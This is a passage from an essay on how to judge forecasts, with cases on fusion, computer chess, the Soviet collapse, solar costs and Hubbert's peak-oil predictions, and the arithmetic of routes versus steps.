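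Someone who starts out surer that a technology will arrive should lower their estimate less after a long wait. With p at 99.9% and d at 20, 60 empty years lower the chance only to 98%, and if p is exactly 1, no wait can lower it. But such confidence needs a very strong argument that covers every hurdle. The sun proves that fusion is possible, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone can sell fusion electricity at a profit.

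If Bhabha had meant a 90% chance and a mean wait of 20 years, the formula would give fusion about a 21% chance today, 71 years later. That is probably too low. His d was only a guess, and the only evidence the formula includes is the time that has passed. Researchers now reach temperatures and energy yields that were out of reach in 1955. These results are evidence for fusion, but may be weaker evidence than people working on it feel, since researchers could also make steady progress towards a reactor that never becomes profitable.

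The formula also assumes that people keep trying. Nobody has tried to dig canals with nuclear explosives since the programmes closed, so the lack of such canals since then reflects politics and is very weak evidence about whether the method could work.

### Counting only the technologies that exist

Suppose people confidently predict 100 technologies and 40 of them arrive. If a writer picks ten familiar inventions and looks up who predicted them, all ten outcome forecasts will have been right. The same would be true if 90 of the technologies had arrived, or only 10, so the perfect score doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed. Statisticians call this mistake survivorship bias. To avoid it, someone has to write the list in advance. Kahn and Wiener did, and Albright's judges accepted fewer than half of the 100 forecasts on it.

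The same bias affects which forecasters people remember. Luu tried to avoid it by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found that every one he checked had a poor record. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3%. Kurzweil's admirers claim 86% for the same list of his predictions. Luu had to choose forecasters who had done well from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. He is also a strict grader, and some of the predictions he marked wrong may still come true. Even so, fame as a futurist seems to be poor evidence of forecasting skill.

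A long delay doesn't prove that a technology has failed. Turchi recalls that engineers used to tell the thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which uses electric power to push a spacecraft. By 2022 hundreds of spacecraft were using it, so anyone who had taken the joke as a reason to say "never" would have been wrong. This is a good example for people who still believe in fusion, but Turchi could choose it only because the technology arrived, and nobody keeps a list of the technologies that attracted the same joke and then disappeared.

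Turchi attributes the success of electric thrusters to how quickly engineers could build and test them, learn from each one and try again. Fusion machines have mostly been too big and expensive for that. The ITER collaboration began in the 1980s, and builders started work on the site in 2007. WKMS gives 2039 as the current estimate for its first energy-producing reactions, so a single attempt will have taken about half a century. Turchi, who works for a fusion company, thinks smaller and cheaper designs could speed up progress.

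Start-ups are now testing that idea. Helion says it based its 2028 target on work with seven prototypes. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a machine called SPARC. On the company's blog, Shankland (2026) predicts in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC will be the next machine to get more energy out of its fuel than goes in. Both companies have an interest in sounding confident. But if Helion is delivering fusion electricity to Microsoft at the end of 2028, sceptics should change their minds, and if not, its backers will have to admit they were wrong about something.

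## Does a forecast count as right if the event came about by another route?

If fusion power arrives, it may come from a design that Bhabha never imagined. A grader can mark his outcome and mechanism forecasts separately, but deciding how much credit he deserves is harder. If his reasoning depended on a route that failed, he may have been lucky, and his next forecast deserves less trust than his record suggests.

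In the cases below, people correctly forecast an event that then came about at least partly by another route.

| Forecast | Expected route | Actual route |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (1957) | Shortcuts like the ones people use | Mostly very fast search |
| The Soviet Union will break up (Amalrik, 1969) | War with China, on top of internal decay | Reform, revolt in eastern Europe and nationalism, with no such war |
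| The Soviet empire will break up (Collins, early 1980s) | Too many borders and too few resources | The same events, with military costs as one of several causes |
| Solar power will become cheap (investors, 2000s) | New materials that need no silicon | Ordinary silicon panels, made in huge numbers |

### A chess champion that searched instead of thinking

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon had read out the paper at a banquet in November 1957. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include their reasons. They thought that researchers were beginning to understand heuristics, the rules of thumb that let people solve a problem without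 working through every possibility. Computers could use the same rules, and some programs already did, though Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

Simon's own chess programs followed this plan. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, they modelled the highly selective search of a human player, while stronger programs such as Deep Thought relied on massive computing power. IBM's engineers developed Deep Thought into Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997. Deep Blue used chess knowledge that grandmasters had helped to tune, but it examined about 200 million positions a second, unlike a human player.

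Simon and Newell's date was 30 years too early. Without the date, their forecast that a computer would become chess champion was right, if beating the champion counts as being champion. But their reasoning was much weaker than this success suggests. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reprints the memories of a sceptic who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". He was right that this program would not lead to a champion in ten years.

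A second route appeared in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. So a computer would probably have overtaken the human champion eventually even if IBM had never built Deep Blue. But neither route would have worked without computers far faster than any that existed in 1957.

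### A Soviet collapse without a Chinese war

In late 1969 a London quarterly published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, an essay by the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik. His answer was no. Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future* reported that he expected internal upheaval and war with China to bring the country to a disastrous end. Reeve, in *New Notes from Underground*, says Amalrik predicted full-scale guerrilla war by 1980 and collapse by 1985.

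Amalrik expected one event to lead to the next. The war would draw Soviet forces to the Far East, Germany would reunite, Moscow would lose eastern Europe, and nationalists in the Soviet republics would then break up the country. The war never happened, but communist governments across eastern Europe fell in 1989 after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to send troops to save them. Germany reunited in 1990, and the Soviet republics became independent states in 1991. Amalrik correctly forecast most of the later events but was wrong about their cause.

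How much credit he deserves depends on whether his argument needed the war. Kirkus Reviews (1970) took him to mean that a war would finish off the Soviet Union but that the more fundamental problem was internal. The magazine Al Majalla likewise describes him as arguing that both the Soviet state and its communist system were heading for self-destruction. On that reading, something else could have triggered the collapse, and he deserves a good deal of credit. But he also gave the war a date and had the collapse begin with it, so he can't have thought it a minor detail.

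The American sociologist Randall Collins forecast the Soviet collapse from a general theory of how states grow and decline. Hall recalls in *On collapse of USSR* that Collins first presented the argument in the early 1980s and published it in 1986. In the blogger Welsh's summary, the Soviet Union had fewer resources than the West and a central position with more borders to defend, especially once China became hostile. Stanford University Press' *Macrohistory*, describing a later book by Collins, adds that in his theory revolutions start at the top, when a state runs short of money, rather than simply from popular discontent.

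Collins named a source of pressure but didn't specify what event would set off the collapse, so the events of 1989 to 1991 fit his account better than Amalrik's. Military spending and a war in Afghanistan did strain the Soviet state. But it had spent heavily on its military for decades without collapsing, and historians also blame economic stagnation, Gorbachev's reforms and nationalism. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, accepted that Collins had predicted the collapse but thought his success "may be a piece of luck", because the explanation might be wrong.

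A single success can't settle that disagreement. Collins's forecast was unusual, which counts somewhat in its favour. In *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, Brzechczyn quotes the scholar Achim Siegel's judgement that even in early 1989 only a few theorists, and not the most influential ones, could imagine where events in eastern Europe might lead. Collins therefore can't have succeeded by repeating what everyone else believed. But every empire ends at some point, so the base rate favoured his forecast.

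### Cheap solar power from ordinary panels

In the 2000s the silicon in solar panels was expensive, and investors backed start-ups that coated glass with thin films of other materials. One of these companies, Solyndra, went bankrupt in 2011, after the price of silicon panels fell sharply. Its investors were right that solar power would become cheap, but they lost money because they had bet that thin films would be the route.

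Solar panels are now about 50 times cheaper than in 2000, mainly because manufacturers made so many of them. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, which created a market. Chinese companies then built much larger factories, costs fell, and lower prices attracted more buyers.

Most official forecasters missed this. For years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, showed the world installing solar panels at a roughly constant rate, while the real rate kept rising. The agency says its scenarios only show where current policies would lead and are not forecasts. But governments kept adding policies, and cheaper panels made the next policy easier to afford, so scenarios that held policy fixed left out much of what was driving the growth.

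An analyst could have done better without knowing any engineering. For decades, prices had fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made doubled. The trend had held through many changes of technique, so there was good reason to expect further improvements even though nobody could say which would come next. However, the trend gave no date, because prices fell with production, and production depended on how much governments and customers bought.

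### How much credit does the forecaster deserve?

Suppose Anna and Ben each give an event an 80% chance. Anna thinks that her favourite route has a 70% chance of bringing it about. That leaves only 10 percentage points for all the other routes, to cover the 30% of cases in which her favourite fails. She is in effect saying that if it fails, the event has a one-in-three chance. Ben gives his favourite route only 30%. He has 50 points left to cover the other 70% of cases, so he still gives the event a 71% chance if his favourite fails. In general:

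P(event if the route fails) = (P(event) − P(route works)) / (1 − P(route works))

If both favourite routes fail and the event happens anyway, Anna and Ben get the same good Brier score of 0.04 on the outcome alone. If a grader instead scores the probabilities they implied for the event once those routes had failed, Anna gets 0.44 and Ben gets 0.08. Ben deserves more credit because he thought the event would probably happen even if he was wrong about the route.

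Simon, Newell and Amalrik gave no such probabilities, so nobody can score them this way. But a grader can ask how much of each argument would remain without the failed route. Very little of Simon and Newell's would remain, because they based their forecast on progress with heuristics. More of Amalrik's would, because he had described a weak state as well as a coming war.

The grader should rely on what the forecaster wrote before the event, because afterwards almost anyone can claim to have had several routes in mind. Better still, the grader can ask the forecaster in advance how likely the event would be if the expected route turned out to be blocked.

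### Many routes or many steps

Ben's confidence is reasonable only if the other routes are real and don't all fail together. Suppose an event could happen by any of five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working. By the rule used for the bridge, the event has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of happening. If the routes are also equally likely to work first, a forecaster who names one of them should expect to be wrong about the route in four out of five cases where the event happens.

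Now suppose that all five routes depend on one condition, which holds 40% of the time. The event then has at most a 40% chance, however many routes there are. If each route still has a 30% chance overall, it must work 75% of the time when the condition holds. At least one route will then almost certainly work if the condition holds, so the event's overall chance is just under 40%.

A third possibility is that the event needs every step to succeed, as the spread of a new technology does. If there are five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the event has only a 33% chance, even though each step looks much more likely than any of the routes did.

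| What the event needs | Chance of the event | Chance after one route or step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five independent routes, at 30% each | 83% | 76% |
| Any of five routes, at 30% each, that share a condition | 40% | 14% |
| All of five independent steps, at 80% each | 33% | 0% |

The last column matters when people follow a forecast over time. If the routes are independent, one failing barely reduces the chance of the event. If they share a condition, each failure is also evidence that the condition doesn't hold, and the chance falls from 40% to 14%. A forecaster who stays equally confident after several routes have failed is therefore assuming they failed for unrelated reasons.

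People can describe the same event either way. In 1957 an optimist could have listed five routes to a computer chess champion: human-like shortcuts, fast search, special-purpose chips, learning from practice games, and a library of master games. A sceptic could have listed five steps: much faster computers, enough memory, a good way to judge positions, a sponsor, and a champion willing to play. With the percentages above, the optimist would have put the chance at 83% and the sceptic at 33%.

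Whether an item is a route or a step depends on whether the event could still happen without it. Human-like shortcuts were a route, because they failed and a computer won anyway. Faster computers were a step, because nothing on the optimist's list would have been enough without them. Most events need some of each. If strong play could come from any of three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. If it also requires that computers get faster and that someone pays, each with an 80% chance, multiplying by 0.8 twice lowers the total to about 42%.

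Both lists are easy to pad. The optimist has counted one route twice, because special-purpose chips are mainly a way to search faster. The sceptic can lower the total to 26% just by adding a sixth step at 80%. The sceptic should also estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, since a sponsor is much easier to find once computers are fast enough to come close to beating the champion. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other four then has a 95% chance, the total is 65%, about twice the original figure.

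Shared conditions are harder to spot, even for people whose job is to look for them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had failed independently one time in ten, all five would have failed together once in 100,000 times. But the builders had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart, and a single fire damaged all five. Anyone who argues that an event will happen by one route or another, as in the claim that AI would defeat humanity by some means nobody has foreseen, needs to look for a shared condition that could make every route fail.

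### Why people misjudge unnamed routes

As the flood and Poland experiments showed, people often find an event more likely when someone adds a plausible cause. Tversky and Kahneman also tested this with a description of a woman called Linda, written to make her sound like a feminist and not like a bank teller. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, the blogger Jason Collins reports a version in which 86 people ranked five statements about her from most to least probable. Some lists included "bank teller" and others "bank teller and feminist". The combined statement got an average rank of 3.3 and the simple one 4.4, so people rated the less probable statement as more probable. Nobody saw both statements, so people can't have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not feminist" merely because the two stood side by side.

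A detailed story can make people overestimate how likely an event is, but it doesn't always. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people in a preregistered replication of a later study that had used Linda and a man called James. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that it comes from the ambiguity of the word "and". FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, therefore records the result as mixed.

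People also give too little weight to causes that aren't listed for them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a diagram with three of the branches missing, so they should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

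| Group | "Other", with all six branches shown | "Other", if people had allowed for the missing branches | "Other", as people estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened diagram | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students, second shortened diagram | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics, first shortened diagram | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, while students with the same diagram gave it less than a third. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference may not mean much.

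In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Likewise, someone who hears a forecast and can think of only two ways for the event to happen may underestimate its total probability, even after the forecaster has said that there are others.

Listing more routes, the obvious remedy, can also bias people. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge an event more likely when its separate cases are spelled out, although the event hasn't changed. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski later looked for this effect and found no evidence of it. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that spelling out the cases often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of them easily. They suggest that the extra detail makes the event harder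 to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

In the car experiment, the full diagram showed how large "all other problems" should have been, but nobody has a full diagram for a one-off event. A forecaster could estimate how often events come about by unlisted routes from a large set of old forecasts that recorded both the expected route and the actual one. Mullins and Albright, however, graded only whether the events happened, not how.

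## What did Hubbert's peak oil forecasts get right and wrong?

In March 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, told an oil-industry meeting in Texas that American oil production would peak within about fifteen years. Manga (*M. King Hubbert*, 2023) credits him with introducing the idea of "peak oil" that year. Hubbert specified an outcome, dates and a mechanism, and published his reasoning, so readers can check each part. American production peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, but it later rose to new records.

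### A fixed area under the curve

Hubbert (1956) began *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* by pointing out that oil production could not keep growing at its early rate. From 1880 to 1930, American crude oil production grew by 7.9% a year, doubling every 8.7 years. At that rate, annual production would have reached about 1,700 billion barrels by 2025, more than the 1,250 billion he thought the whole world could ever produce.

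Oil takes millions of years to form, so for practical purposes the supply is fixed. On a graph of yearly production, the area under the whole curve is all the oil that anyone will ever produce, and it can't exceed the amount that was in the ground. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, so it has to reach a maximum in between. Hubbert allowed for "one or several maxima".

To date the peak, Hubbert needed to estimate how much oil the United States would ever produce. He took an existing estimate of 110 billion barrels for the country's land area, raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. Companies had already produced 52.5 billion of those 150 billion barrels by the start of 1956, half of them in the previous 16 years. Production was still rising, but it could not rise much longer and still leave enough oil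 for a gradual decline, so Hubbert put the peak at about 1965. When he raised the total to 200 billion barrels, adding the equivalent of eight East Texas fields, the peak moved only to about 1970.

For the world, Hubbert used his total of 1,250 billion barrels and assumed that production would peak at about two and a half times its 1956 rate. That put the peak at about 2000. He noted that a higher maximum would make the peak earlier and a lower one would delay it.

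### Why extra oil barely moved the date

In 1956 Hubbert drew his curves by hand. By 1959 he had adopted the logistic curve, according to Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*. If C is the oil produced so far and Q is the oil that will ever be produced, yearly production on a logistic curve is:

P = kC(1 − C/Q)

Here k is the growth rate at the start, when hardly any of the oil is gone. Production at first grows along with C, but the shrinking share of oil left holds it back more and more. Production peaks when exactly half the oil is gone.

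The wait for the peak follows from the ratio of oil left to oil used, which is Q/C − 1. On a logistic curve this ratio shrinks at the constant rate k, and at the peak it equals 1. The number of years to the peak is therefore:

T = ln(Q/C − 1) / k

The table sets C at 52.5 billion barrels. The second column uses a k of 6.5%, and the third uses the k that makes the curve match the 2.42 billion barrels the United States produced in 1955.

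| Total oil, Q (billion barrels) | Years to peak, k = 6.5% | Years to peak, k matched to 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 9 |
| 200 | 16 | 17 |
| 400 | 29 | 36 |

The peak date changes little as Q increases, because Q appears inside a logarithm. With k at 6.5%, an extra billion barrels delays the peak by about 38 days if Q is 200 billion, and by only 16 days if Q is 400 billion. When production is growing fast, it uses up even a huge new supply quickly.

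This made the forecast look firm. If critics said that Hubbert had underestimated the country's oil, he could raise his estimate by a third and the predicted peak would come only five years later. But the date is more sensitive to errors in k than to errors in Q. With Q at 200 billion barrels, a k of 5% puts the peak 21 years away and a k of 8% puts it 13 years away. The formula also assumes that production follows a single, symmetrical hump.

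An error in the estimate of total oil, Q, affects the height of the peak more than its date. On a logistic curve, the highest yearly production is kQ/4, so doubling Q from 200 to 400 billion barrels at the same k doubles the height of the peak but delays it by only 13 years. A forecaster who badly underestimates the oil may therefore get a reasonable date and still be far out on how much the country will produce.

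### American production since 1956

The next table compares actual crude oil production, in millions of barrels a day, with logistic curves for Hubbert's two totals, both matched to 1955 production. The curves have the same areas as the ones he drew and peak within about three years of his dates, but they aren't his originals.

| Year | 150 billion in total | 200 billion in total | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
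| 1970 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 1990 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2018 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| 2025 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 13.6 |

Hubbert is famous for forecasting that US oil production would peak in 1970, but that date came from his "what if" case. His own estimate of the total recoverable oil put the peak in 1965. Mullins counted a forecast as correct if it missed by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, which is less than three years for a nine-year forecast. Production peaked in 1970, so Hubbert's main forecast was five years early and failed this test, while his alternative passed.

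Hubbert was also partly lucky to get the exact year right. From 1957 to 1968, the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil in the state, kept more than half of the state's producing capacity shut to support prices. Without those limits, production would probably have risen sooner and might have peaked sooner. A bell curve is also nearly flat at the top. World Oil's *Supply and Demand* describes one fitted to American production that stays within 2% of its maximum for about ten years and peaks in 1976, six years after the actual peak. Even so, Hubbert deserves credit for predicting in 1956, when production was still growing, that it would begin a long decline in about fifteen years.

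The decline was slower than the rise, partly because Alaska, which Hubbert's estimates did not cover, began sending large amounts of oil south in 1977. Resilience's *The US crude production peak is not symmetrical* (2011) suggests that higher prices also slowed the decline. Hubbert had foreseen part of this, writing that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil underground and that better methods would probably soften the decline without changing the date of the peak by much.

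Hubbert did not foresee that American oil production would recover. In the late 2000s, companies began to extract oil trapped in dense shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018. The United States had produced 200 billion barrels by about 2010, matching Hubbert's higher estimate of all the oil it would ever produce, and more than 250 billion by the end of 2025. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) thinks that American shale oil probably peaked in 2025 at just over 9 million barrels a day, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026). OPEC expects American supply to grow only modestly until 2030 and then level off.

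Hubbert's own paper included a smaller example of this from Illinois. Oil production there rose after 1905, when geologists could find fields only from rocks visible at the surface, and then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, and by 1940 production had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert knew why this had happened and expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

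His other forecasts in the same paper were less accurate and attract less attention. He thought American natural gas production would peak in about 1970 at around 14 trillion cubic feet a year. It peaked in 1973 at about 22 trillion, and shale has since lifted it to nearly 40 trillion. He expected Texas oil production to peak in about 1965, but it peaked in 1972, and Texas now produces far more than it did then. He expected world coal production to peak in about 2150 at three times its 1956 level, or 6 billion tonnes a year. The world already mines about 9 billion tonnes a year.

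### Does the curve hold for conventional oil?

Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional oil in the lower 48 states, and that this oil did follow his curve. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* reports that production there peaked when companies had extracted 48.5% of the oil they would ever recover, very close to the 50% at which a logistic curve predicts the peak.

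The 48.5% figure shows that production followed a roughly logistic curve, but not that anyone could have known the total in 1956, because the analysts estimated the total from the production record itself. Dividing the logistic equation by C gives P/C = k(1 − C/Q), so analysts plot P/C against C, draw a straight line through the points and take Q as the value of C where the line reaches zero. If production has been roughly logistic, this method will nearly always put the peak near the halfway mark.

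A rougher check is to subtract shale oil from production in 2025, which leaves about 4.5 million barrels a day. Alaska and the deep water of the Gulf of Mexico supply about half of that. The remaining 2 million or so is conventional oil from Hubbert's original area, compared with 1.2 million on the higher curve. Without shale and the new regions, production would have kept falling, though more slowly than on that curve.

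The defence is fair in one respect, since Hubbert said in 1956 that his totals covered oil "producible by methods now in use". *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, also treats his forecast as conditional on the technology and rate of discovery of the time. But that condition reduces his forecast to a much weaker one, that American production will peak and keep falling unless someone finds a much better way to get oil out. Hubbert had considered better methods and thought they would only slow the decline.

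### How often do oil regions follow a bell curve?

Brandt collected production records up to 2004 for 139 regions, ranging in size from American states to continents. He set aside 16 because their production had several widely separated peaks or was too erratic to fit any simple curve. Two of these were Illinois and Ohio, which Hubbert had used as examples. Six more regions were borderline cases, including Saudi Arabia and the former Soviet Union. Together, these 22 regions produced 36% of the world's oil.

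For the other 123 regions, Brandt compared a bell curve with one that rises and falls in straight lines and one that does so exponentially. The bell curve fitted best in 59 regions and the other two in 26 each, while 12 had no clear best fit. He then tested versions of each curve that could fall at a different speed from their rise, penalising them for the extra flexibility. Only 74 regions had declined for long enough to be included in this second test.

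| Best-fitting curve | Same speed up and down | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 5 | 14 |
| Straight lines | 6 | 10 |
| Exponential | 7 | 25 |

Brandt could not choose a best-fitting curve for the remaining seven regions. The symmetrical bell curve that Hubbert's followers normally use fitted best in only 5 of the 74 regions. Production had risen faster than it fell in 67 of them, with a median growth rate of 7.8% a year and a median decline of 2.6%. The bell curve fitted large regions no better than small ones. Some of Hubbert's followers had expected a better fit in large regions because the decisions of thousands of producers should average out. Brandt points out that producers all respond to the same prices and regulations, so their decisions are not independent.

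He did not test whether the curves could predict anything. He thinks a symmetrical curve may still be the best choice before a peak, when nobody can yet measure the decline. He also warned that some of the declines in his data might prove temporary. He counted the United States and Texas as past their peaks, and both have since set new production records.

*An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves* argues that a bell curve can always approximate oil production, because production starts at zero, reaches one or more maxima and returns to zero. This claims far too much, since production with two peaks forty years apart also starts and ends at zero, and a forecaster who used a single bell curve for it would be badly wrong for decades.

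### The total that kept growing

A 2009 review for the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) lists the main features of Hubbert's method as a logistic curve for discoveries, symmetrical production and a total that the analyst supplies from outside the model. Economists objected most to the total. Morris Adelman, an oil economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the amount of oil in the ground hardly matters because companies extract whatever is worth the cost, and that amount changes with prices and technology.

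Evidence for this predates the shale boom. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s Unreliability-1* tested Hubbert's method on the San Joaquin Valley in California and the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, and found that it underestimated recovery in both. Companies' early reports of a field's size are nearly always too low, so the known total grows for years after discovery. Hubbert adjusted for this, but evidently not by enough. The Permian later became the centre of the shale boom and now supplies nearly half of American crude oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* argues that Hubbert's followers also dismissed the effect of technology on recovery without evidence.

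In the formula, oil production peaks when C, the amount extracted so far, reaches half of Q, the total recoverable amount. If Q keeps rising, the halfway mark rises too, and the peak comes later.

The economists' case also has a weakness. Oil prices rose about tenfold between 1973 and 1980, and American companies drilled more wells than ever before, yet production in the 48 states did not return to its peak. High prices brought it back only after more than thirty years, and only with a new technique. A 1975 forecast that higher prices would soon restore American production would have been wrong about the timing, just as Hubbert was wrong about the long run.

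### The world peak of 2000

Hubbert expected world oil production to peak in 2000 at two and a half times the rate when he wrote. Production was about 15 million barrels a day in 1955, so his maximum was just under 40 million. The world passed that level before 1970. In 2000, it produced about 68 million barrels of crude oil a day, and production was still growing.

By Hubbert's reasoning, such fast growth in production should have brought the peak forward, because it uses up a fixed total of oil sooner. But his estimate of that total, 1,250 billion barrels, was far too low, so the peak did not come. The world had produced that much by about 2015.

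Later forecasters raised the total and made new predictions. Kenneth Deffeyes, an associate of Hubbert's, calculated that the world had used half its oil by 16 December 2005. In *Peak Oil*, Mohr and Evans found published dates for the peak ranging from 2004 to 2047. The UK Energy Research Centre was more cautious in its main 2009 report, which considered only conventional oil. It judged that a peak was likely before 2030. This may have been right, since the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2018 that conventional crude oil had peaked in 2008.

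Total oil supply has continued to grow, apart from an interruption in 2026. According to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026), the IEA expects supply to fall by 4.8 million barrels a day in 2026 and then rise to an average of 108.1 million in 2027, about 2 million more than in 2025. These figures include liquids from natural gas and other fuels that Hubbert left out. The war with Iran, not depletion, caused the fall in 2026 by cutting exports through the Strait of Hormuz.

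### From running out of oil to running out of buyers

Most forecasters who now expect a peak think falling demand will cause it, chiefly as people switch to electric vehicles. Hubbert's geometry allows this, since the area under the production curve may be smaller than the amount of oil in the ground. But Hubbert expected the peak to come from depletion, which would tend to make oil scarce and expensive, while falling demand would tend to make it cheap and leave some of it unsold.

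The two best-known forecasters disagree about whether that peak is in sight. The IEA publishes several scenarios. Evans's *IEA* (2026) explains that "current policies" includes only measures already in law, while "stated policies" adds firm plans not yet in force. *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026), from the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group hostile to climate policy, reports that demand under stated policies rises to about 103 million barrels a day by 2030 and later declines. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) gives just over 101 million for 2035, and describes a new case in which governments respond to the war by electrifying faster.

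OPEC expects no peak in demand before 2050 in its main projection. TRT Haber's *OPEC, küresel enerji tüketiminin 2050'de yüzde 23 artmasını bekliyor* (2026) reports that OPEC also considers a scenario with faster progress in energy technology, in which demand peaks.

| Projection from 2026 | Demand (million barrels a day) | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, faster response to the war | 97 in 2035, 85 in 2050 | Before 2035 |
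| IEA, stated policies | 103 in 2030, 101 in 2035 | About 2030 |
| OPEC, faster technology | Under 107 in 2050 | After 2035 |
| OPEC, main projection | 113 in 2030, 124 in 2050 | None by 2050 |

OPEC's members depend on oil for much of their income and want companies to invest in more of it, so they have an interest in forecasting growth. The IEA's record gives no strong reason to trust its dates either. It used to expect a peak by 2029, but in November 2025 it published a projection of 113 million barrels a day by mid-century. Mint's *India to drive global oil demand growth, with consumption rising 3% annually* (2026) reports an IEA figure of 106 million for 2035. That is five million more than under stated policies, so the figure probably comes from the current policies scenario. Whether the IEA forecasts a peak depends largely on what it assumes governments will do.

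OPEC and the IEA disagree even about the current year. In October OPEC still expected global oil demand to grow by 200,000 barrels a day in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global oil demand to see slower growth in 2026* (2026). The IEA that week expected a fall of 2.6 million, according to The Tribune's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.6 million barrels per day* (2026). OPEC's forecasts would put demand in 2027 about 2.8 million barrels a day above its 2025 level, while the IEA's would put it 0.6 million below. One of them will look clearly wrong within about a year, long before anyone can check their figures for 2050.

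### What was "it must peak" worth?

Hubbert deserves little credit for claiming that production of a finite resource must peak. That claim is about as safe as an undated forecast can be, and it is equally true of American oil, Texan gas and the world's coal.

Hubbert's argument that production of a finite resource must eventually peak rules out extending exponential growth indefinitely. That was worth saying in 1956 to an industry whose production had doubled repeatedly. But the argument could not establish how much oil the industry would eventually be able to recover, and nearly every practical decision depended on that. Hubbert urged the country to develop nuclear power because he expected natural supplies of oil and gas to fall short of demand within a few decades. US supplies did fall short for about forty years, but shale production then ended the shortfall, so a planner who had expected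 it to be permanent would have been wrong.

A peak is also an unusual event to forecast, because a later record can show that it wasn't the peak. The engineer's forecast, by contrast, stays true once the bridge has been replaced. American oil production appeared to have peaked in 1970, and for 48 years a grader would have marked Hubbert right. Since 2018 a grader would have marked him wrong, unless the forecast covered only conventional oil. If production now levels off and falls as OPEC expects, 2025 or a year soon after may look like the real peak, though a new way of extracting oil could lead to a higher one.

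Hubbert deserves credit for forecasting when American oil production would peak, which he did using a geological estimate of total recoverable oil and a measured growth rate. His forecast was good for about four decades. But he and many of his followers mistakenly treated the total as fixed by geology, when it also depended on what engineers would later learn to do. The certainty that production would peak did not make the estimate of the total more reliable.

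## Can investors know that a market will fall without knowing when?

Unlike oil production, share prices have no physical limit, yet investors often say just as confidently that an expensive market must fall, even if they can't say when. Every stock market falls from time to time, so this prediction is useful only if the forecaster also says how far prices will fall and from what level. Suppose an index grows by an average of 6% a year with a volatility of 16%. A 20% fall from some future peak is then certain, but the formula for the falling lake gives only about a 35% chance that the index will ever fall to 20% below today's level.

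### Greenspan's question

In a December 1996 speech, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high, leaving them open to a long decline like Japan's (Greenspan, 1996). He did not answer the question or say when prices might fall. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed less than 1% lower the next day, though the Los Angeles Times (1996) called the effect of his words dramatic.

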